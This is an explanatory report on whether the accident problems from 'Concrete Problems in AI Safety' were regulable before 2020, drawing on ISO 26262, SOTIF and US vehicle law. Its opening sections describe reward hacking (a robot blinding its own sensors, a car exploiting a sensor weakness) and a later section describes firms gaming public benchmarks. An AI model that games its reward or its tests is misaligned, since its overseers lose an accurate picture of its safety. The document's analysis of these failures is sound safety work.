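# Which of the 2016 accident-risk problems in AI could already be regulated before 2020

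## The five accident problems of 2016 and the safety standards of the time

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, and no programmer writes that behaviour out in full, so the system can do harm its designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, named five ways this happens. The six worked at Google Brain, Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI. Whether a government could have regulated any of the five problems before 2020 depends on the problems themselves and on the safety standards engineers already had, which an outsider might have used to check a firm's work.

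### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system built for it caused harm. The definition excludes deliberate misuse and attacks by outsiders, and they treat privacy and fairness as related but separate subjects. They also avoid the debate about superintelligent machines because they think accidents can be discussed more precisely in terms of the practical faults of present-day machine learning. Their list is therefore a reasonable one to give a regulator, who deals with existing products.

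"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office with common cleaning tools. The paper sorts the robot's possible failures by where the design went wrong.

The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, the formal score that the system learns to maximise. The system then does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Side effects arise when the score covers one task and ignores everything else in the surroundings. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A penalty for breaking the vase protects only the vase, and the robot might still short out a socket or damage a wall. Reward hacking also starts from a wrong score, but the system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might disable its own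 vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through.

The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer knows the right objective but evaluating it takes too much time to do often. For the office-cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers train on a proxy that is easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything is a good check on this, but the robot can only ask occasionally.

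The remaining two problems occur when the objective is right but the system still acts badly because it has too little data, poorly chosen data or a model too simple for the job. Safe exploration concerns what the system tries while it is learning. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data, $p_0$, and the distribution the system meets in use, $p^*$, as when a robot that learned to clean offices goes to work on a factory floor. The model should usually perform well on $p^*$, and it should also detect when it is performing badly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of speech recognisers, trained on clean recordings, that did poorly on noisy speech while reporting high confidence in their wrong transcriptions.

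The paper's abstract classes both safe exploration and distributional shift as bad behaviour "during the learning process". For distributional shift that is slightly misleading, because the damage usually comes once the trained system is in use. The five problems also overlap. A proxy that is easy to evaluate can omit harms that the full objective would have penalised, which makes side effects more likely, and it is easier for the system to game. Having a person approve every risky experiment would make exploration safer, but it runs into the oversight problem because the learner may act too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

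Research on the five problems was uneven in 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" found a sizable body of earlier work on exploration and distributional shift, and much of its sections on these problems reviews that work. Earlier work was scarcer on reward hacking and side effects, and to a lesser extent on oversight, and the paper describes its treatment of these three as exploratory and its suggestions as preliminary. Its explanation for the gap is that side effects are more likely in complex environments and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, so simple systems had given researchers little reason to study either problem.

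Amodei and colleagues consider safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems. Engineers also had a practical solution, which was to program safeguards by hand. For example, a helicopter that learns by trial and error can have a fixed rule that overrides the learned behaviour and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but they doubt it would work for an agent running a power grid.

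However, even when the research literature is large, regulators have nothing to enforce until an industry or a government turns the research into requirements. In engineering, these requirements usually take the form of technical standards.

### Technical standards and their legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or methods for a product or process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of them, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical equipment. Agreement here means consensus, which an ISO/IEC guide reproduced by the Standards Council of Canada (2021) defines as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a company that dislikes a clause can be outvoted, but a whole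 sector that keeps objecting usually has to be accommodated.

A full International Standard takes longer to produce than a publicly available specification (PAS). According to ISO (2025), a technical committee first reaches consensus on a draft of the standard, which then needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. A confirmation vote on the final text follows. ISO publishes a PAS in response to an urgent market need, once a working group or an outside organisation has reached consensus. After six years at most, ISO either turns the PAS into a full standard or withdraws it. ISO/PAS 21448:2019, which deals with cars that work as built but not well enough for the situation, is one example. A regulator who relies on a PAS gets the industry's current thinking early but has to expect the text to change.

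Neither kind of document is law. ISO (2019), in its guidance on legal statements, describes its standards as voluntary and says that requiring compliance with the law is outside their scope. The same rule applies to specifications such as the PAS. *The 'Standard' in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also distinguishes standards from mandatory technical regulations by whether compliance is voluntary, although the article finds the agreement's definition too unclear to prevent disputes. Most standards remain voluntary. According to the *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023), from the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, a comparatively small share of standards support regulation.

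A voluntary standard can still become binding on a firm, most directly when a law refers to it. According to the information site StandardsPortal, a US agency may adopt a standard unchanged by incorporating it in a regulation or by citing its title. Anyone subject to the regulation must then meet the standard. ANSI's *ISO IBR Standards*, a list of ISO standards that US federal regulations incorporate in this way, includes ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of testing laboratories. So a government can adopt existing standards for the laboratories that test a product as well as for the product itself.

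Standards also gain force less directly, through type approval and the courts. In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. If the approval rules require proof that an electronic system is safe, the manufacturer can offer compliance with a recognised standard as part of that proof. This route is mostly unavailable in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. When an injured person sues, a standard can serve as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. Compliance does not normally guarantee that the manufacturer wins, and a departure from the standard does not prove negligence by itself, but it can be hard to defend before a jury, which gives manufacturers a reason to comply.

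### Functional safety

The established standards for machines with electronics belonged to functional safety, the discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning equipment acceptably low. The general standard is IEC 61508. The IEC published its first edition in parts from 1998 to 2000 and a second in 2010, and railways, process plants, nuclear power and machinery have their own versions. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019) name the standard's two principles: a safety life cycle, which is an engineering process for finding and eliminating design errors, and a probabilistic analysis of what happens when parts fail.

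Under the second principle, each safety function has a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous operation, the level sets a numerical limit on the rate of dangerous failures. At level 3 the rate must stay below one failure in ten million hours, or roughly one in 1,140 years, and the limit at level 4 is ten times stricter.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. The first edition, of 2011, applied to passenger cars up to 3,500 kilograms, and the second, of December 2018, extended the scope to all road vehicles except mopeds. Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could bring about and rate each one on three scales:

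- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the injury could happen;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, for how hard it would be for a typical driver to prevent it.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. An event with the highest rating on every scale gets ASIL D, and in general each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. For example, a fault that could make a car swerve at speed gets level D if the engineers judge that the result could be fatal (S3), that the car is often in such a situation (E4) and that the driver could do nothing (C3). If the same swerve could happen only in very rare conditions (E1), the level drops by three, to A. Below A, the standard requires only ordinary quality management.

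The level then determines how much work the firm must do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software development techniques in the relevant part of the standard, each recommended more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. Graceful degradation, in which a system sheds functions in an orderly way when something fails, is highly recommended at levels C and D. Independent parallel redundancy, a second system doing the same job, is highly recommended only at D. An assessor can check which of these techniques the firm used. The definitions behind the initial ratings leave more room for judgement, so two manufacturers can rate the same hazard differently in good faith.

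### Harm with nothing broken

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the first edition of ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed, even where separate performance standards exist, as for adaptive cruise control. The 2018 edition repeats this exclusion in the part that contains the hazard analysis.

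The division makes sense for conventional electronics, because a written specification determines whether a brake controller has computed the right pressure. A learned component, however, can fail without any part being defective. For example, a camera system that has learned to recognise pedestrians from pictures might fail to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of board across the road, because hardly anyone in its training pictures looked like that. The car would then not brake, even though the camera and chip work and the software runs exactly as its programmers intended.

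Salay and colleagues explain why this is normal for machine learning. A trained model almost always has some error rate. Its training set is only a subset of what it will meet in operation, and may under-represent dangerous cases, which tend to be rare. Developers can estimate the error rate statistically, but a particular car may experience a different one. They also cannot rely on the model's confidence to reveal errors. Mohseni and colleagues point out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence when the data shifts.

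The underlying problem is specification. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can state a component's requirements completely and verify each stage of development against the one before. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats the lack of a complete specification for something like a pedestrian as an obstacle to safety assurance, because a specification can cover an unlimited range of inputs and a training set cannot. Salay and colleagues suggest that developers could use a partial specification, such as requiring a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall, to filter out false detections. This would not help with pedestrians the system fails to detect.

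Mathematical proof was not a general solution either. Amodei and colleagues cite the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system as a success, but add that the method is often not feasible for modern machine learning. Some older techniques, such as a rule against reusing variable names, have no counterpart in a trained network. According to Mohseni and colleagues' account of the 2017 analysis, about 40% of the standard's software safety methods do not apply to machine learning.

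The scope of the word "malfunction" is debatable. Salay and colleagues considered a self-driving car that breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner (a side effect) and another that exploits a weakness in its sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to other cars (a reward hack). They trace both to faults in the reward function and conclude that they fit within ISO 26262 as it stood. Mohseni and colleagues, however, hold that the standard cannot account for a component's inability to comprehend its environment. Both positions can hold if a badly written reward counts as a design fault and a limited detector does not. But a reward function is easier to call faulty after a crash than before one, because an assessor working in advance needs some account of what the designer intended and some way to find out that the function departs from it.

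This report treats standards, test methods and incidents up to 31 December 2019 as available to a regulator, and uses anything later only for comparison. At that date, the second edition of ISO 26262 was a year old and ISO/PAS 21448 was in its first year. In December 2019, Mohseni and colleagues at Texas A&M University and the chip maker NVIDIA wrote that automotive software safety standards had not fully evolved to deal with machine learning.

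## How to judge whether a safety problem can be regulated

Regulators can write their own requirements, and sometimes do so before an industry is ready. A regulator might therefore have been able to act even though automotive standards still lagged behind machine learning at the end of 2019. To judge whether one could have, this report applies the same five questions to each accident problem. No statute lists them in this form, but each has some basis in US vehicle safety law.

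1. Can an outsider recognise the failure? Someone who did not build the system must be able to tell from its behaviour that it has failed in the relevant way.
2. Is there a metric? An inspector needs a number, or a plain yes or no, that tracks the harm.
3. Is there a defensible threshold? The regulator needs evidence for drawing the line at one value instead of another.
4. Is there a repeatable test? Two laboratories that test the same product in the same way should get the same answer.
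5. Is there a party who must answer for the result? Somebody has to face a penalty or lose the right to sell.

### What "objective terms" means

The US Congress passed its vehicle safety act in 1966. The main provision, now section 30111 of Title 49, requires every federal vehicle standard written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to serve a real safety need, be practicable and "be stated in objective terms". A 1966 House of Representatives report explained that the last condition meant objective measurement should settle whether a product complies, without subjective judgement.

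The second and fourth questions come from this condition, and the first partly does too. The third draws on the other two conditions, because a regulator has to show that a limit is achievable and that it makes people safer. The fifth is there because the act makes manufacturers answerable for the vehicles they certify. NHTSA (2020) says it buys new vehicles that are already certified and tests them.

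### The crash-test dummy case

The leading decision on objective terms is *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged a 1971 revision of Standard 208 that would eventually require cars to protect people in a crash without their doing anything, which in practice meant airbags. NHTSA wanted this because only 20 to 30% of occupants used lap belts, and between 1 and 5% used a lap and shoulder belt together.

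The revised standard set numerical test conditions and limits. In the main test, the car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with an instrumented dummy inside. The dummy's chest could decelerate at no more than 60 g (sixty times the acceleration of gravity), apart from very brief peaks. The load on the knee and upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. A severity index for the head, calculated from the strength and duration of the deceleration, could not exceed 1,000.

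NHTSA had specified the test dummy by reference to J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which the court found too imprecise. The same car could pass with one compliant dummy and fail with another. The neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies could both meet the chest specification and still record very different decelerations. The head had to be shaped like a human head and have a pliable covering, but J963 did not give the covering's thickness.

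According to the court, a test is objective if it gives identical results under identical conditions, a rational procedure can demonstrate the result decisively, and compliance depends on instrument readings rather than opinion. The judges took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had criticised the dummy in its comments to NHTSA but later urged the court not to strike down the standard because of it.

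NHTSA called the dummy the best available, though it never claimed that the dummy was fully objective, and promised a better specification later. It also promised to disregard a failed government test if the dummies had caused the result to differ from the manufacturer's own. The court called this second promise illusory, because officials would have to decide case by case what had caused the difference.

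The judges accepted that NHTSA could require manufacturers to develop technology that did not yet exist, but not that it could require them to develop the measuring device, a test dummy, at the same time. They struck down the paragraph that prescribed the dummy and told NHTSA to specify any new one in terms that would give comparable results among testing agencies. They also postponed the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had done so.

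Standard 208 would have done well on most of the five questions. Anyone can recognise an injured passenger, the standard had metrics and limits, and manufacturers faced a penalty of up to $1,000 for each non-complying vehicle. It failed only the fourth question. The court did not decide whether the dummy was a good predictor of human injury, which bears on the second question. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later court summarised the decision as finding that the dummies had not replicated several characteristics of the human body. That seems to go further than the 1972 decision, which concerned consistency between dummies.

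One of the three judges, William Miller, dissented. He thought "objective" should mean measurable, and that the standard consisted of the injury limits, which were measurable. He argued that NHTSA could complete the test specification later, as long as manufacturers had it a reasonable time before the deadline. He also warned that his colleagues were postponing a promising safety device indefinitely, and he was right about the delay. His reading would make new technology easier to regulate, but this report follows the majority because NHTSA was still using the majority's definition in 2020. A reader who prefers Miller's view can judge more generously any problem that has a metric and a limit but no settled test.

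The Sixth Circuit decided a related case the following year, *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973). NHTSA had also planned to apply the now-invalid injury limits to front seat belts. Ford wanted the court to send the whole belt requirement back to the agency, but the court held that the belts had to meet Standard 209, an older standard with detailed requirements for the webbing's width, strength, stretch and other properties. Laboratories knew how to test belts against Standard 209, although those tests could not show how well a person would survive a crash. A regulator that has no test for a whole system can sometimes use a test for one part instead.

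### The same requirement applied to an AI driver

The objective-terms requirement caused difficulties for self-driving cars before 2020. Google asked NHTSA how the existing standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the "driver". However, one standard requires warning lights to be visible to the driver, and the agency had no way of testing whether a light was visible to a computer, so it said it could not find the car compliant until it had a test or an equivalent standard.

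NHTSA had made little progress on this by 2020. In May 2019 it was still asking the public, in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, how to test and verify compliance for vehicles without manual controls. In December 2020 the agency withdrew the part of its reply to Google that barred a manufacturer from certifying a car the government could not test, but the agency's own tests still had to be repeatable and reproducible.

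US vehicle law is strict about this, but other regulators can rely more on human judgement. American meat inspectors, for example, have long examined carcasses by sight and smell. Even the 1972 majority allowed visual observation where nobody could disagree about the result, such as whether a dummy's arm had left the car during a rollover. A test can therefore satisfy the fourth question by using trained people instead of an instrument, if they reliably reach the same answer.

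### Performance, design and process rules

A performance rule requires a measured result and leaves the means to the firm, as the injury limits in Standard 208 did. A design rule prescribes the means. A process rule requires the firm to carry out and document certain steps, such as a hazard analysis, without requiring a particular result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call design rules technology-based regulation and process rules management-based regulation. They distinguish the three types by the stage at which the regulator intervenes, with process rules applying when the firm plans, design rules when it acts and performance rules when the results appear.

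| Kind of rule | Example | What an inspector checks | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Chest deceleration of no more than 60 g in a 30 mph crash | The measured result | Results are cheap to measure |
| Design | A brake worked by a foot control | Whether the part is there | Firms are alike and their technology is stable |
| Process | A written food safety plan with limits chosen by the firm | The plan and the records | Results are costly to measure and firms differ |

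Many standards combine performance requirements with design requirements, which are easy to check but can become outdated. The US brake standard sets a stopping distance, a performance requirement, and requires a foot control, a design requirement. Google's car might have met the stopping distance but could not meet the foot control requirement. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it took NHTSA until June 2026 to propose dropping the pedal requirement for cars without manual controls while keeping the stopping distance.

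The conditions in the table follow Coglianese and Lazer's argument about costs. If a regulator can cheaply measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, a performance rule is usually better because firms can look for the least expensive way to comply. If firms do similar things with stable technology, the regulator can work out a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. When neither condition holds, firms know much more than the regulator about their own risks, so the regulator may do best to make them use that knowledge.

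Food safety shows why a regulator makes this change. Meat inspectors cannot see or smell most bacteria, so in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each stage of processing and identify the points where they could control them. The plant sets a limit for each point, checks that the limit is met and keeps records. The department does not approve a plant's plan beforehand, but its inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

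In 2019, most machine learning products differed greatly from one firm to the next and changed quickly, and their rare failures were expensive to measure. This helps explain why the first safety standards engineers turned to were largely process requirements.

### A duty to try and a checkable result

One could object that if a process rule needs no metric, a government can regulate anything, and the five questions are irrelevant. In 2019, a government could have ordered every developer to write a plan for preventing any of the five problems and fined those who did not.

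Process rules are real regulation, backed by inspectors and penalties, and they can change what firms do. A Massachusetts law requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but does not require them to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

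They explain such results with a simple model. Planning costs the firm $C_p$, and carrying out the plan is worth $M$ to it, which may be negative. The firm learns $M only after planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, $E(M)$. If $E(M) - C_p < 0$, the firm will not plan unless someone makes it. If $M$ then turns out to be positive, the firm will carry out the plan in its own interest, so a duty to plan is enough.

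A duty to plan is not enough when $M$ is negative. Suppose a car maker's analysis finds a hazard that would cost 3 million dollars more to fix than the firm would save. The firm will fix it only if the expected penalty for leaving it is more than 3 million dollars, and the regulator can impose that penalty only if it can tell whether the hazard has been fixed. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably the one in which firms need a push both to plan and to carry out the plan. They also point out that a firm has reason to hide a measure that would benefit the public at the firm's expense.

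A duty to try is therefore different from a duty to achieve a result that can be checked. US vehicle law imposes both. A manufacturer must take reasonable care when it certifies a car, and the car must meet the standard when NHTSA tests it. A careful manufacturer can still sell a car that fails the test. If the law required only reasonable care, an inspector could establish that the manufacturer had been careful, but not that the car was safe.

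Process rules differ in how close they come to a checkable result. The Massachusetts law imposes a duty to try. The meat rule goes further because the plant must commit to limits that an inspector can compare with the records, and the department can test the meat. But it works only because everybody agrees on what contaminated meat is. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government at least generally understands what it wants to achieve, even if it cannot measure it well. If outsiders cannot recognise the failure, a regulator has no good way to tell a serious plan from a useless one.

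NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) later made a similar distinction between engineering measures and process measures, and placed both functional safety and SOTIF among the process measures. The law firm Honigman's summary, *U.S. Department of Transportation Seeks Public Comment* (2020), describes engineering measures as performance metrics, thresholds and test procedures, which correspond to the second, third and fourth questions.

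### Three verdicts

Each problem receives one of three verdicts, as of 31 December 2019:

- Ready: the answer to all five questions is yes for a recognisable class of products. A regulator could have written a performance rule and checked it.
- Partly ready: an outsider can recognise the failure and there is a party to hold responsible, but the metric, the threshold or the test is missing or covers only part of the problem. A regulator could have written a rule for that part, or a process rule that produced something checkable, such as a limit the firm must set and then meet.
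- Not ready: the most a regulator could have written is a duty to try.

The verdict can depend on the product. A problem may be partly ready in cars, which have an established regulator and a long history of testing, but not ready in household robots. Deciding between "partly ready" and "not ready" also takes some judgement, because almost any process rule produces a document that an inspector can read. The problem is partly ready if that document commits the firm to something specific enough that an outsider could examine the product and find the firm had not done it.

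### Common errors

The error most relevant to machine learning is treating a research benchmark as a conformity test. NHTSA made much the same error with its dummy. The SAE subcommittee responsible for J963, the dummy's specification, noted in May 1971 that the document was meant to describe a research tool, was written in general terms and could serve only as a guide. Researchers use a benchmark to compare methods, and it is adequate for that purpose if better methods tend to score higher. A conformity test must determine whether a particular product passes or fails, and the manufacturer has a financial interest in the result. If the benchmark is public, a firm can train its system on it and raise the score without making the product safer.

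It is also a mistake to accept a precise number without asking whether it has much to do with harm. NHTSA observed that it could legally fix the dummy's design with detailed drawings. Every laboratory would then have had the same dummy, but its neck might still have moved nothing like a human neck.

A regulator can demand a result that nobody has yet achieved, as long as it is not impossible and there is a way to measure it. The 1972 court rejected the car makers' argument that a regulator has to wait until engineers have solved the problem. So a lack of good methods for preventing side effects, for example, would not by itself make side effects "not ready".

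A regulator that can act after an accident could not necessarily have regulated the problem beforehand. NHTSA, for example, can investigate a safety defect and pursue a recall even where no standard covers the fault. It may still have been unable to write a requirement when nobody had been hurt and the fault was one possibility among many.

The verdicts do not rank the problems by danger. A problem can be "not ready" because its failures are subtle or unusual, and such failures may do more damage than those that are easy to test for.

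## Testing for distributional shift with the automotive standard SOTIF

By 2019, the car industry had a published specification that dealt with much of the accident problem of distributional shift. ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which engineers call SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as well as misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

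The specification's introduction lists two limitations that are close to distributional shift, although the specification does not use that term. One is a function's inability to understand the situation and operate safely, and ISO explicitly includes functions that use machine learning. The other is a lack of robustness when sensor inputs vary or the environment changes.

SOTIF's scope limits its use to a regulator. ISO intended the specification mainly for emergency systems, such as automatic braking, and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of SAE's scale of driving automation. The car controls either steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, and the driver supervises throughout. Engineers may consider the specification for higher levels, but additional measures might be necessary.

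In SOTIF, only the short statement of objectives at the start of each main clause is normative, meaning that a firm must meet it to claim compliance. Everything else is informative, including all the formulas and test methods. A firm can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them.

### The four scenario areas

ISO divides the scenarios a car may meet into four areas, according to whether the system handles them safely and whether the engineers know about them.

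| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

At the start of development, areas 2 and 3 may be too large. Engineers shrink area 3 by discovering its scenarios, which then move to area 2. They shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. Area 4 plays no further part in the process.

A distributional shift can fall into either of the unsafe areas, area 2 for known scenarios or area 3 for unknown ones. Engineers already know that snow thrown up by a snowplough can suddenly blind a sensor, so that scenario is in area 2. If the system mistakes a road sign of an unfamiliar design for a vehicle, that scenario stays in area 3 until somebody discovers the problem. Engineers should reduce area 2 to an acceptably small level and support this with statistics. The goal for area 3 is less strict and much closer to a duty to try, because engineers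 should reduce it as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort".

### From the functional description to the release decision

The firm begins by writing a description of the function, which covers its purpose, when it is active, how much control it has over the car, which sensors it uses, which environmental conditions it depends on and its known limitations. The firm updates this description whenever later work reveals a new limitation. The description is useful to a regulator because it commits the firm to a statement of where the system should work.

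Engineers then identify hazards, using a method similar to the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 but without assigning a safety integrity level. They can still use the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability to decide how much testing a hazard needs. In one example of a hazard, a car with radar-based emergency braking brakes hard on a busy suburban road when nothing is in the way, and the car behind runs into it.

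At this stage the firm also has to specify acceptance criteria, such as a validation target that testing must meet before release. The target could be a minimum distance driven with no more than a certain number of failures. The firm can base it on accident statistics or on similar systems already on the road. A firm that has neither may choose another target and justify it. ISO mentions two principles that could support such a justification. Under the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), the remaining risk of a new system should not be significantly higher than that of comparable existing systems. This lets a firm accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces the risk from others by enough to compensate. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the firm weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further.

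The engineers then look for triggering events, the conditions that set off the hazardous behaviour. They can start from a component's known weaknesses and ask which situations would expose them, or start from the environment and ask how it would affect the system. For example, a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can may return a radar echo that looks like an obstacle. A low sun can impair a camera, and a heavy woollen coat can impair an ultrasonic sensor.

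The firm can accept a triggering event if the probability of a hazardous event is below the validation target and there is no situation in which a particular vehicle systematically fails. ISO gives the example of a structure that always makes the car brake excessively. Such a structure might barely affect the average risk across a whole fleet, but it would endanger a commuter who passes it every morning.

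If a triggering event is not acceptable, the firm modifies the function or restricts its use. It can improve the sensors or the algorithm, limit the strength or duration of the braking, or have the system hand control back to the driver. It can also make the system detect when the car has left its operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather conditions for which the firm designed the system.

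Verification then deals with area 2, the known unsafe scenarios. Engineers reproduce these in simulation, on a test track or on the road, and check that the system behaves as expected. In the braking example in Annex A, they eliminate every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can. The firm accepts the remaining false braking because it assumes moving cans are very rare.

Validation deals with area 3, where nobody can list the cases. The suggested methods include long drives, fleet tests, and randomised inputs such as flipped images or false radar targets. For each method, the firm chooses a test length and explains the choice. It should also explain why the resulting distribution of inputs is representative of real operation. This second explanation is the part of the specification most directly relevant to distributional shift. The firm writes it, and the clause that asks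 for it is informative (non-binding).

Finally, the firm reviews the evidence and decides on release. It can recommend acceptance if the tests covered the specified uses, the system can reach a state without unreasonable risk when necessary, and testing was sufficient and revealed no hazardous unintended behaviour. If such behaviour occurred but the firm has evidence that the risk is not unreasonable, it can recommend conditional acceptance. Otherwise it must reject the release. The specification ends with this decision, and only the 2022 edition added monitoring of the cars after sale.

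### Training data

Annex G applies the same thinking to machine learning done before the car is sold. The firm collects data from structured tests, simulation and ordinary roads. People then label the features the system must learn, such as road edges, motorcycles and emergency vehicles, and others can check the labels. After training, engineers test the system on the training data against pass/fail criteria, such as acceptable rates of false and missed detections.

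ISO warns that this test may be insufficient, because the system may have learned coincidental patterns in the training data. For example, if nearly all the motorcycles in the recordings appeared in sunshine, the system could have learned to associate motorcycles with strong shadows and would still pass. ISO suggests adding a second database, which the firm collects and labels separately, with its own pass/fail criteria. The firm should also check each step of the data process for sources of bias, considering the coverage and diversity of vehicles, drivers, routes, driving conditions and labels.

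An inspector could check most of this, for example by confirming that a separate database exists and counting how many of its pictures show snow. But the annex contains no minimum numbers, and a second database does not help much if the same firm collected it in the same cities in the same summer.

### How much false braking is acceptable?

Annex B gives a worked numerical example for automatic emergency braking. The system brakes when its confidence that an object is present is high enough, a collision is likely enough, and little enough time remains. If a stray radar echo meets all three conditions, the car brakes unnecessarily.

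The engineers first set aside faults in hardware and software, which fall under ISO 26262. They then model two cars travelling at the same speed, one behind the other. The front car brakes without reason, and the driver behind reacts. The engineers simulate this many times, drawing the gap between the cars and the driver's reaction time from known distributions. This gives the probability $P$ that false braking at a given speed causes a collision.

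The next step uses traffic statistics. If $N$ cars each travel an average of $K$ kilometres a year and have $A$ rear-end collisions between them, then the average distance between collisions is $NK/A$. The engineers do this separately for each speed limit, because false braking at different speeds has different consequences. The distance $D$ to drive in testing is

$$D = C_a \cdot P \cdot \frac{NK}{A}$$

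where $C_a$ is an assurance coefficient, a safety margin the firm chooses.

For illustration, suppose there is one rear-end collision per 5 million km and a 10% chance that a false braking causes one. Ten false brakings then cause one collision on average, so the system may brake falsely no more than once per 500,000 km if it is to cause no more than one collision per 5 million km. With $C_a = 1$, the test distance is also 500,000 km.

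ISO's aim is that emergency braking should not expose the user to a higher risk of rear-end collision than people normally accept in a car without it. But its calculation allows false braking alone to cause as many rear-end collisions as now happen for all reasons. The total could therefore double unless the system also prevented some collisions or the firm chose a larger margin. A regulator who used the method would have to decide how much of the existing accident rate to allow for false braking.

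The test drive should also cover a range of conditions. Annex B gives the example of collecting 50% of the data by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, with 65% in clear weather, 10% under overcast skies, 7% in rain and 5% each in heavy rain, fog and snow. These figures are only illustrative, and the weather percentages add up to 97%.

### The stopping rule

Annex C answers the related question of when a firm may stop testing. The firm sets a target incident rate $\lambda$, the highest acceptable number of unintended behaviours per kilometre. If the car completes a distance $\tau$ without any, where

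$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{\lambda}$$

then the firm can claim with confidence $\alpha$ that it has met the target. ISO takes the rule from a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on testing safety-critical software.

The formula assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, so they occur independently and at a constant average rate. A car with exactly the rate $\lambda$ then has a probability of $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ of covering the distance $\tau$ without an incident. For 95% confidence, the firm needs this probability to be at most 5%, because a car with a higher rate would be even less likely to cover the distance without an incident. Setting $e^{-\lambda\tau} = 0.05$ gives $\tau \approx 3/\lambda$.

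In the braking example, $\lambda$ is one false braking per 500,000 km, so the car has to drive about 1.5 million km without one to reach 95% confidence. With no extra margin, the Annex B formula gives a distance of only 500,000 km, and driving that far without a false braking would give about 63% confidence. A firm that wants 95% from the formula could set the assurance coefficient to 3.

A run without incident shows that the true rate of incidents is probably no higher than $\lambda$. ISO wrote that the run shows a rate "greater than or equal to" $\lambda$, which must be a mistake, since driving without incident cannot show that incidents are frequent.

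If an unintended behaviour occurs during the run, the firm cannot always fix it and repeat the original distance $\tau$, because Littlewood and Wright's analysis shows that the additional distance may have to be longer. These distances can also be impractical to drive, so Annex C allows the firm to replace some real driving with simulation, as long as it specifies an acceptable split. The rule then depends on how closely the simulation matches real driving.

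The test distance for emergency braking is manageable because false braking is fairly common and visible. Deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied almost the same calculation to fully self-driving cars. Human drivers in America had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a firm would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. The same fleet could cover the 1.5 million km needed to test for false braking in just over two weeks.

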